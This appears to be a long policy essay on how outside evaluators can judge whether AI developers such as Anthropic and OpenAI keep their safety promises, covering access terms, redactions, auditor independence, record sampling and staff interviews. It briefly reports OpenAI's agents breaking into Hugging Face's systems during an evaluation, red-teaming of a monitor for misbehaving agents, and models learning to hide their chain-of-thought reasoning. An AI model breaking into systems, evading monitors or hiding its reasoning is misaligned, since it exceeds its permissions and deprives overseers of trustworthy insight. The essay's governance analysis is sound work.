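| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can challenge the redactions in public | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Amodei's pledge therefore covers METR but not yet SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. Trying out a new partner on a small job first has some merit, but an evaluator that hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason to avoid annoying the company, which decides when the trial ends. It could ask for a fixed end date or written criteria for moving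 up.

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Architecture rarely matters for judging intent, but privileged information (broadly, confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice) matters a great deal. If executives wondered whether a release would break the company's published policy, they probably asked a lawyer, and the reply may be the clearest record of what they knew.

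The privilege exception also lets a company hide awkward discussions by copying in a lawyer. Courts do not treat an email as privileged just because a lawyer was copied in, but an evaluator cannot ask a judge to rule on the claim. The evaluator could instead ask for a privilege log, as used in American litigation, which lists the date, author, recipients and general subject of each withheld document. The log would show whether discussions involving lawyers increased just before a threshold changed.

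### What happened when METR published

The tiers were soon tested in practice. Boero (2026) told French readers in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators. Three weeks later, METR published two documents based on extensive non-public information.

One of them supports that headline. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had held a working veto, it would have had a strong reason to block that second judgement.

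The other document shows how much a company can remove without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep out confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

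That explanation is believable, since a study of how much AI speeds up a company's research is bound to contain information that rivals would want. Still, Anthropic had said in October that it could require only narrowly defined redactions, whereas METR's notice says that the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR may have done the assessment under different terms, or Anthropic may have a broad right that it uses narrowly. An evaluator negotiating now should ask for a written list of the categories of information that the developer can redact.

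METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss more serious, because readers cannot test other interpretations of evidence they have not seen. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. The same problem arises with motive if an evaluator reports only that "we saw the emails and found no sign of evasion". Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement, but they still cannot check the finding.

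Rules about announcing redactions vary as well. In its multi-company pilot earlier in 2026, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note. They also received the draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. This gives readers more information, because they learn whether a reviewer who had read the missing passages considered the cuts reasonable.

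For a report about intent, the evaluator can probably get better terms than METR had for its study of research speed. A rival learns little from knowing that a committee received test results on 2 March and voted on 3 March. The evaluator could therefore ask for a clause that protects dates, the names of the bodies involved and the order of events from redaction, while letting the company remove technical details. Sometimes a technical detail will be part of the motive, for example if an email says that the committee delayed a model because a new training method had failed. Replacing the detail with a neutral summary ("a technical setback") would usually preserve the motive.

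As another partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing the redacted report but giving the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Giving it to the board is of limited use if the board made the decision under examination. Giving it to a regulator would be more useful, because the company would know that someone with legal powers could compare the two versions.

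### OpenAI's terms

In September, OpenAI set out its general position that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that assessors should control their findings, while labs can protect sensitive information.

Agreeing on the scope in advance stops a company from narrowing it once the results look bad, but it also stops the evaluator from following an unexpected lead. If the scope covers "testing before release" and the evaluator reads in an email that someone changed the pass mark, the evaluator may have no right to ask who changed it. One compromise is to set a minimum scope that the company cannot reduce and a procedure for extending it, with a short deadline for the company to respond.

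OpenAI's rule about disclosing major redactions also needs to define "major", because twenty small redactions could remove every date from a chronology. It would be safer to let the evaluator disclose the number of redactions and say whether any affected its conclusions.

OpenAI has allowed substantial access in some cases. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own AI agents. In October they reported finding several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. These projects show that a company will let outsiders look for flaws in its defences, but provide less evidence about whether it would let them read the emails in which managers decided how much to spend on those defences.

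### What the law takes out of the developer's hands

All of these arrangements so far exist because a developer agreed to them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed in September, lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. But the accord is voluntary and does not specify how the evaluations should work.

From 2028, the Illinois audit law, SB 315, will require large developers to undergo audits. But these audits cover only compliance, so the law will help someone evaluating a developer's intentions much less than a duty to hand over board papers would.

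California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents, but Goyal and colleagues point out that it did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated at the time. OpenAI chose to give outside investigators access, on terms that allowed it to redact anything non-public. Some bills in Congress would require audits of the leading AI companies, but until one passes, federal law gives evaluators little help.

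The EU has gone further with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, information and time. The standard for "appropriate" may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues believe these three standards currently correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a developer could meet the lowest standard with black-box access and very little information. The code's access provisions concern evaluations of models, so they do not entitle anyone to read a release committee's minutes.

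The EU's AI Act, which is binding, gives the European Commission stronger powers. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the company behind a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough to judge whether the company is complying or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. Access for these evaluations can extend to source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses.

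This moves control of access from the developer to a regulator. A private evaluator benefits only if the Commission appoints it, and even then the Commission's questions will be about compliance and risk. A developer that refuses the Commission's request for documents risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If it refuses to give METR the same documents, METR can only note the refusal in its report.

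## Choosing and paying the evaluator

The European Commission can question a developer without the developer's consent, but most evaluators need an invitation. The developer chooses them, often pays for their work, and can decline to invite them back. CNA reports that experts already worry about the independence of evaluators because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Good contract terms only partly solve this, because an evaluator who is free to publish a damning finding may still be slow to reach one.

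### How an honest judgement bends

Credit ratings provide some evidence of how money influences evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

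An evaluator that takes no fee may still need the developer's goodwill. It can't study unreleased models without access, and a small organisation's reputation may depend on which companies grant it access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist quoted by CNBC (2026), asks whether an auditor will lose business after it publishes an unfavourable report. An evaluator with that worry may, without lying, require more evidence for a harsh finding than for a favourable one.

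Evaluators may also be judging former colleagues or a future employer. METR's founder came from OpenAI, and people with her skills can move from an evaluator to a developer. Working closely with a developer's staff also makes evaluators more sympathetic to them. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

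Judgements of intent are especially vulnerable to bias from how the evaluator is chosen and paid. If a model passes a test of hacking ability, a friendly evaluator and a hostile one will record the same score. But if a manager writes "let's fix this definition before launch", the friendly evaluator may see good practice and the hostile one evasion. A developer could therefore get a favourable report without influencing anyone, by picking an evaluator who already thinks well of it.

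### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from a study of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996, the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports. Plants in the study paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. This suggests that some auditors did not take all the readings.

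Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, which changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
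- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later. These colleges could not audit the plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

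Near the end, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors there reported only 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the back-checks put 59% over it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where a plant looks legal without looking suspiciously clean. The share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit was:

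| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. It also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had improved most.

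Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. Their reports were more accurate, and showed higher pollution, under the new system, in which the plant could no longer hire or fire them and somebody checked their work. Anyone choosing an evaluator therefore can't rely on a firm's good character alone.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The results are also better evidence about fabrication than about sympathy. Many Gujarat auditors apparently made numbers up, whereas staff at an AI evaluator are more likely to read an ambiguous email too kindly. Nobody knows whether the same reforms would reduce that leniency by close to 80%.

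### What carries over to AI developers

Two parts of the Gujarat system could be applied fairly directly to AI evaluation. Someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator, and a fund could pay the evaluator a flat fee whatever the finding. The fee would have to cover the work involved, which for a question about motive might mean months of reading email.

Random assignment is harder because very few organisations can evaluate a leading AI developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the experiment's first year and more wanted to join than the researchers needed. According to CNBC, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, has grown to about 30. Drawing lots among three or four evaluators would achieve little if a developer had good relations with all of them. Having an independent body choose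 between them would still help, because evaluators would gain less from a reputation for leniency.

Of the auditing reforms, back-checks are the hardest to apply to judgements about intentions. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and take a second reading, which nobody can do with a board's motive. A second evaluator can still check the facts behind the judgement, such as who knew what before a vote. But if both evaluators read the same messages and disagree about motive, there is no known true value to settle the disagreement, so paying them for accuracy would in practice mean paying them to agree.

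Later events can test some judgements about how a company is likely to act. An evaluator who concludes that a developer would hold back a dangerous model could write down the probability of that, and others could score the forecast when one of the developer's models next fails its tests. However, this might take years, and one case would be weak evidence of the evaluator's skill.

Gujarat also had a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Plants under the new system presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to see more accurate reports. An AI developer that gets a bad report on its intentions might lose customers or insurance, but at present a regulator is unlikely to shut it down.

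### Bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. As Boero summarises the argument, a large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside to spot dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

Some evidence suggests that close supervision works. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) studied American banks that got extra attention because they were among the largest in their supervisory district. These banks' loans were less risky than those of similar banks elsewhere, and the banks did not grow more slowly or earn less. But the study measured how much attention supervisors gave the banks, not whether they worked on site at the banks.

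Bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise have a mixed record. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its own failings. He reported in 2009 that its supervisors were too deferential to banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, said it dismissed her the next year for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without settling who was right. An AI evaluator's managers could apply the kind of pressure Segarra described if they feared losing access for the whole organisation, so the people who write the report need some protection from their managers as well as from the lab.

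Bank examiners also have powers that METR lacks. They work for a public authority, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff, whereas METR has only six people at Anthropic. He expects those six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This seems right for a general review of the company, but six people could thoroughly investigate one question about one decision if they were free to ignore everything else.

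### Accenture and METR

In September 2026, Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly. On the same day, AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter on embedded evaluators. As The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports, the letter said that evaluators should at a minimum meet these conditions:

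- AI companies at the frontier do not own or govern them.
- They have no other significant commercial business with those companies.
- They accept no payment or reward that depends on what they find.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its model Claude, some of them to help install it for clients. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises a similar concern about companies that run private tests of AI models while doing business with the developers.

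Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fee, which a small startup might not be. It also expects to work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But Accenture's business selling Claude is probably a bigger problem than the fee. If its evaluators at Faculty found that Anthropic's executives had deliberately evaded a safety promise, their report would embarrass the consultants who are selling Claude to Accenture's clients. This conflict would remain even if Faculty worked for free. It matters less when Faculty tests whether a safeguard works, because others can repeat the test, and it would not be a reason to reject that part of Faculty's work.

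METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and CNBC reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But it gets free access to developers' models, and an older METR statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that companies also provided credits for computing power. With $71 million, METR could probably pay for its use of public models. It can't buy access to an unreleased model or a committee's email, so it would still depend on developers for what matters most in judging intent.

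David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Boero describes the broader complaint that Anthropic has links to the AI safety movement that METR came from. People in that movement tend to hold similar views of the risks. An evaluator who already believes that careful companies should stay at the frontier may too readily accept that belief as Anthropic's real reason for a decision that also suits the company. Shared beliefs can also make an evaluator stricter, because someone who holds them may take Anthropic's promises more seriously.

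METR's record is some evidence that Anthropic has not simply captured it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. But METR had criticised an argument, and nobody knows how Anthropic would respond to a finding that its leaders had acted in bad faith.

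### The case for embedding and the case against

Embedding helps an evaluator judge intent mainly because the evaluator is present when decisions are made. An evaluator who arrives after a threshold has changed gets the documents that people kept and the reasons they now remember. An embedded evaluator could have heard whether biologists were complaining about the old wording before any model came close to the threshold. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, and hundreds of colleagues would struggle to keep up a false story for months.

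An evaluator's closeness to a company's staff also causes problems. Staff may ask the evaluator to help improve a draft policy, and the evaluator may later have to judge why the company adopted it. Daily contact also makes the company's habits seem normal. For example, an evaluator might stop noticing that every awkward test result leads to another round of testing.

Embedding evaluators looks worthwhile for collecting evidence but riskier for deciding what the evidence means. Splitting these jobs is one way to get most of the benefit. The embedded team would record who knew what and when, and people who had never worked at the company would judge the motive.

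### Safeguards

Outside funding is the most popular remedy. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay assessors. This is close to Gujarat's central pool. Anthropic also says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Who selects the evaluator matters at least as much as who pays, because a developer that can choose among externally funded evaluators can still choose the most lenient one. Donors and governments have their own interests too, so an evaluator should disclose who funds it.

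Some lawmakers want governments to license evaluators. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would use licensed "independent verification organizations", and California enacted two laws on such bodies in September. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and helped draft language for the federal bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could end up "rubber-stamping" to keep developers' business. That fear is reasonable, but Gujarat's auditors also had government certificates, and a licence helps only if the licensing body checks the evaluators' work.

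Rotating evaluators is also weak on its own. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three consecutive years, but false reports continued because the plant chose the next firm. With so few AI evaluators, it makes more sense to rotate individuals than organisations, and to stagger the changes so that someone on the team always knows who really makes the decisions.

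A cooling-off period reduces the incentive for an evaluator's staff to favor a developer that might later hire them. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave the job. An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule, and also stop former employees of a developer from judging decisions made while they worked there. A long ban would make it harder to recruit from an already small group of experts, so the evaluator might have to pay people during the waiting period.

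Second reviewers can reveal unintended leniency. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied American banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did, so a bank's rating depended on who examined it, even if both groups were honest.

When the judgement is about intent, the second reviewer should see the evidence before the first reviewer's conclusion, and the report should include any disagreement. Anthropic's current arrangement makes this difficult. Boero reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects secrets but excludes the colleagues best placed to notice if the team has become too sympathetic to Anthropic. The contract could let the evaluator choose one or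 two outside readers, bound by the same confidentiality terms.

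## Examining records and questioning staff

An evaluator with access to a developer will find more documents than anyone could read and hundreds of staff who might explain them. The company may have rewritten slide decks or coached managers before the visit, which takes only hours, but it can't easily change what it spent last year.

### Which sources are hardest to stage

Sources of evidence about intent run roughly as follows, from the hardest to stage to the easiest:

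1. Spending and compute records, such as payroll, invoices and logs of which teams used the company's chips. Banks and cloud providers often hold matching copies, so a forger would need their help. These records reveal what the company gave up for the sake of a goal, but rarely why.
2. Contemporaneous decision logs, meaning votes, tickets, messages and drafts that date from the decision itself. They reveal who knew what, and which reasons people gave each other. Formal minutes are the weakest of these, because whoever writes them knows that lawyers may read them. Automatic timestamps and edit histories are better.
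3. Internal dissent. A written objection proves that somebody raised a problem, and the reply often reveals what the decision-makers cared about more. A company would struggle to invent a convincing dissenter, but it can easily discourage real ones, so a lack of dissent is weak evidence of agreement.
4. Later explanations, including interviews. People tidy up their reasons afterwards, sometimes without noticing. Their accounts are most useful for finding records and for comparing with them.
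5. Public statements. They fix what the company promised, but they are poor evidence that it meant the promise.

A promise OpenAI made in July 2023 shows why evaluators should first examine how a developer uses its resources. The company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new safety team's work, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more. An evaluator could compare logs of chip use with the refused requests to see what the team asked for and what it got, even if managers disputed what the 20% referred to.

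The ranking is less helpful for working out why a company acted as it did. An evaluator can't tell from chip logs whether a company never meant to keep its promise or ran short of chips. To find out, the evaluator needs messages and interviews, which are easier to stage. It makes sense to establish the facts from the sources that are harder to stage, then ask whether the reasons people give fit those facts.

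Evaluators also need to check the reasons for commercially costly acts. Replying to a critic, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety at commercial cost, such as keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations compelled the company to act in several cases. For Mythos, an evaluator could look for a February forecast of the lost revenue and check whether Anthropic had enough computing power to sell the model widely at the time.

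### Drawing a sample

Good records are no use if the evaluator reads the wrong ones. Suppose that a release committee made 400 decisions last year, and the records of 8 of them would reveal something about its motives. The evaluator has time to read 40. If it picks them at random, the chance of missing all 8 is:

(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (353/393) ≈ 0.43

The first fraction is the chance that one particular revealing record is among the 360 left unread. The second is the chance that another one is too, and so on for all 8. The evaluator therefore has about a 57% chance of finding at least one. It would have to read 124 records for a 95% chance.

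If the company picks the 40 records, it can take them all from the 392 harmless ones, and the evaluator may find nothing. This requires no falsification, and an honest manager who picked "representative" decisions might do it by accident.

An evaluator can improve its chance of finding a revealing record by guessing where such records are. Suppose 60 of the 400 decisions were made in the weeks before a launch, and 6 of the 8 revealing ones are among them. Reading 30 of those 60 and 10 of the rest, chosen at random within each group, raises the chance of finding at least one to about 99%. But if the guess is wrong and all 8 are among the other 340 decisions, the chance falls to about 21%. An evaluator who isn't sure should probably split its reading more evenly between the two groups.

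Random sampling can only find records that are on the list being sampled. If someone removes the revealing records beforehand, even a perfectly random sample will miss them. The evaluator can check the list against sources that the person who keeps it does not control, such as calendar entries, gaps in ticket numbers and the email server's log. The evaluator may also read a revealing record without recognising it, so the chance of detecting one is lower than the chance of drawing one.

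### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models, according to METR's *Updates* (2026). The reviews are among the most detailed public accounts of outsiders checking a developer's claims against internal evidence. METR was assessing whether the models are dangerous, not Anthropic's intentions, but it still had to decide how far to believe the company.

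The first covered a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for future obligations and published it with an internal review by two Anthropic colleagues. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both documents unredacted. It also saw sample data from tests of the models' behaviour and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds.

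METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on and that the company could confirm or not. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew better could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. Sharing the answers leaves fewer employees who can be interviewed this way, so it would be sensible to do the interviews first.

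Anthropic agreed to the interviews and posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack. METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, and volunteers are a poor sample if the people with something awkward to report don't volunteer. An evaluator of intent would do better to choose interviewees from the recipients of the relevant emails.

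In one of its answers, Anthropic indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A model that is penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the error to miscommunication inside the company. A company's formal representation can therefore be wrong even when everyone involved is honest, and asking for the evidence behind it may reveal the error.

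METR said that its current practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. It said it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, such as the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into its newer models, which METR could not directly verify.

The second review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The METR challenge most useful for judging intent concerned a staff survey. Anthropic had reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But Anthropic's system card (the technical report on the model) showed that three participants had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers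 after someone at Anthropic followed up.

METR thought the follow-up might have pressured the five people to change their minds. It might also have cleared up a misunderstanding of the question. Reading the follow-up messages would help to show which happened, as would asking each of the five separately why they changed their minds. Whatever the reason, an evaluator should always ask for the first set of answers.

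Some of Anthropic's private answers made it look less competent but more candid. It told METR that one set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at sabotage than the company had reported. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the model and slightly increased its expectation that other experiments contained undetected errors. Volunteering mistakes is some evidence of good faith, though a company could also be choosing which mistakes to disclose.

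Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and advised readers to use its review of the original. Focusing on the original is also a good rule for judging intent, because a first version is better evidence of what a company would have claimed if nobody had checked.

In May, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a survey question as a negative one. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion based only on the evidence in that report, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had since suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields. Mowshowitz summarises a fourth review, from 20 October, as questioning Anthropic's methods but affirming that the risk was low.

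Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it interviewed staff and had data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Employees had estimated in informal Slack polls that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, however, its models were improving at only about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much. The employees had no obvious reason to lie, but sincere staff can still be badly wrong about their own company. An evaluator should therefore ask them what they saw and did before asking what they conclude from it.

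METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic might have understated the acceleration because it feared helping its rivals, which was its reason for redacting METR's own report. Alternatively, the report's writers might have had less data than METR later saw, or they might have wanted Anthropic to look slower than it was. Evaluators could look for the reason in dated drafts of the public version and the comments in their margins.

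### Judging sincerity in an interview

People are bad at distinguishing lies from truth by watching or listening. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents covering more than 24,000 judges, who had no special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of true statements but 47% of lies. Professionals whose work involves catching liars did no better than anyone else.

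If an evaluator with this accuracy interviewed 100 employees, 10 of whom were lying, it would suspect about 5 of the liars and 35 of the honest people. If someone seems evasive, the evaluator therefore has reason to check their answer against the records, but shouldn't report the impression as a finding.

Auditing experience alone doesn't solve the problem. Jessen Hobson and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, gave auditors excerpts from chief executives' calls with investors, some from companies that had committed fraud and some from companies that had not. The auditors judged the fraudulent companies less accurately than the honest ones, unless the researchers had told them that signs of cognitive dissonance in speech (roughly, the discomfort of acting against one's view of oneself) could help detect deception. Auditors who were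 told this also better identified the sentences related to the fraud.

The researchers' explanation is that auditors learn to overlook signs of fraud, and that the instruction weakens this habit. AI evaluators could easily develop the same habit, since most of what a developer's staff tell them is true. But listening for discomfort could mislead evaluators at an AI company, because an employee who is afraid of losing her job may sound just as uncomfortable as an executive who is hiding something.

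Interviewers detect lies better when they hold evidence the other person doesn't know about. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had Swedish police trainees question people about a staged theft. Some trainees had learned to ask for a full account before revealing the evidence, so that a guilty person might contradict it. They judged correctly whether someone was lying about 85% of the time, compared with 56% for untrained trainees. An evaluator could do the same with a delivery log that shows when an executive received the results of some failed tests. It would ask her to describe the week of the vote and say when she learned the results before showing her the log. A mistaken date might be a slip of memory, so the evaluator should give her a chance to explain it.

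The lie about the theft was a simple one about a single act. But executives often have several real reasons for a decision and can truthfully mention only the best one. An evaluator will find a contradiction only if somebody wrote the other reasons down.

### Who exposes fraud

Judging by fraud statistics, insiders expose more wrongdoing than outside auditors do. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with about 17% of detections and auditors with about 10%. The media and industry regulators each detected more of the frauds than auditors did.

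The gap is wider in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024*, which covers 1,921 cases of people defrauding their own employers. Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, and just over half the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered about 22% of the frauds, compared with 3% for external audits.

Both datasets contain only detected frauds. In later work, Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, and nobody knows who would be best placed to find the rest. Most of the cases in the 2024 report also involve theft from a company, and other employees have good reason to report such theft. They may be slower to report a decision that breaks a safety promise but raises the value of their shares.

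Still, insiders have an advantage that a better auditor can't fully copy, because they were there when it happened, but they often lack a reason to speak. In health care, where American law can give whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed about 41% of the frauds in the 2010 study, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the study's cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of speaking up.

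### Protecting the people who talk

The law protects AI company staff in some circumstances, but perhaps not when they talk to an evaluator. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an accountant who knows that a safety budget was never spent. The employee must also report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem, a list that excludes private evaluators such as METR.

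California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and breaking a voluntary promise is often legal. An employee who tells an evaluator why the board really changed a policy may therefore be protected only by the access contract. The contract should say that staff can discuss anything within the scope, that no manager or company lawyer will attend interviews, and that the company will not try to work out who said what.

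The evaluator has to be careful about promising confidentiality to the staff it interviews. In a team of five, a single distinctive detail can identify the speaker, and a court could order the evaluator to hand over its notes. The evaluator can lower the risk of exposing a source by also interviewing many people who have nothing special to tell, so that the company learns little from the list of names. It can also use an interview only as a lead, then ask for the underlying document through an ordinary request that covers several months of records.

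The company's own account of complaints is a poor substitute for questioning employees. During the pilot review, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its policy relating to sabotage risks. This could mean that employees had nothing to report or that they had concerns but didn't want to report them, and only employees could tell METR which was true.

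Former employees can talk more freely than current ones, but exit agreements may still restrict them. Vox reported in May 2024 that, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Former staff also have biases. Someone who resigned in anger, for example, may remember the worst meetings more clearly than the others.

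David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that people needed to talk about their culture. An evaluator couldn't do much to check such a broad judgement. It would be better to ask him which warnings had appeared in early drafts of a report and who, if anyone, had asked for their removal, since someone in his position would probably know.

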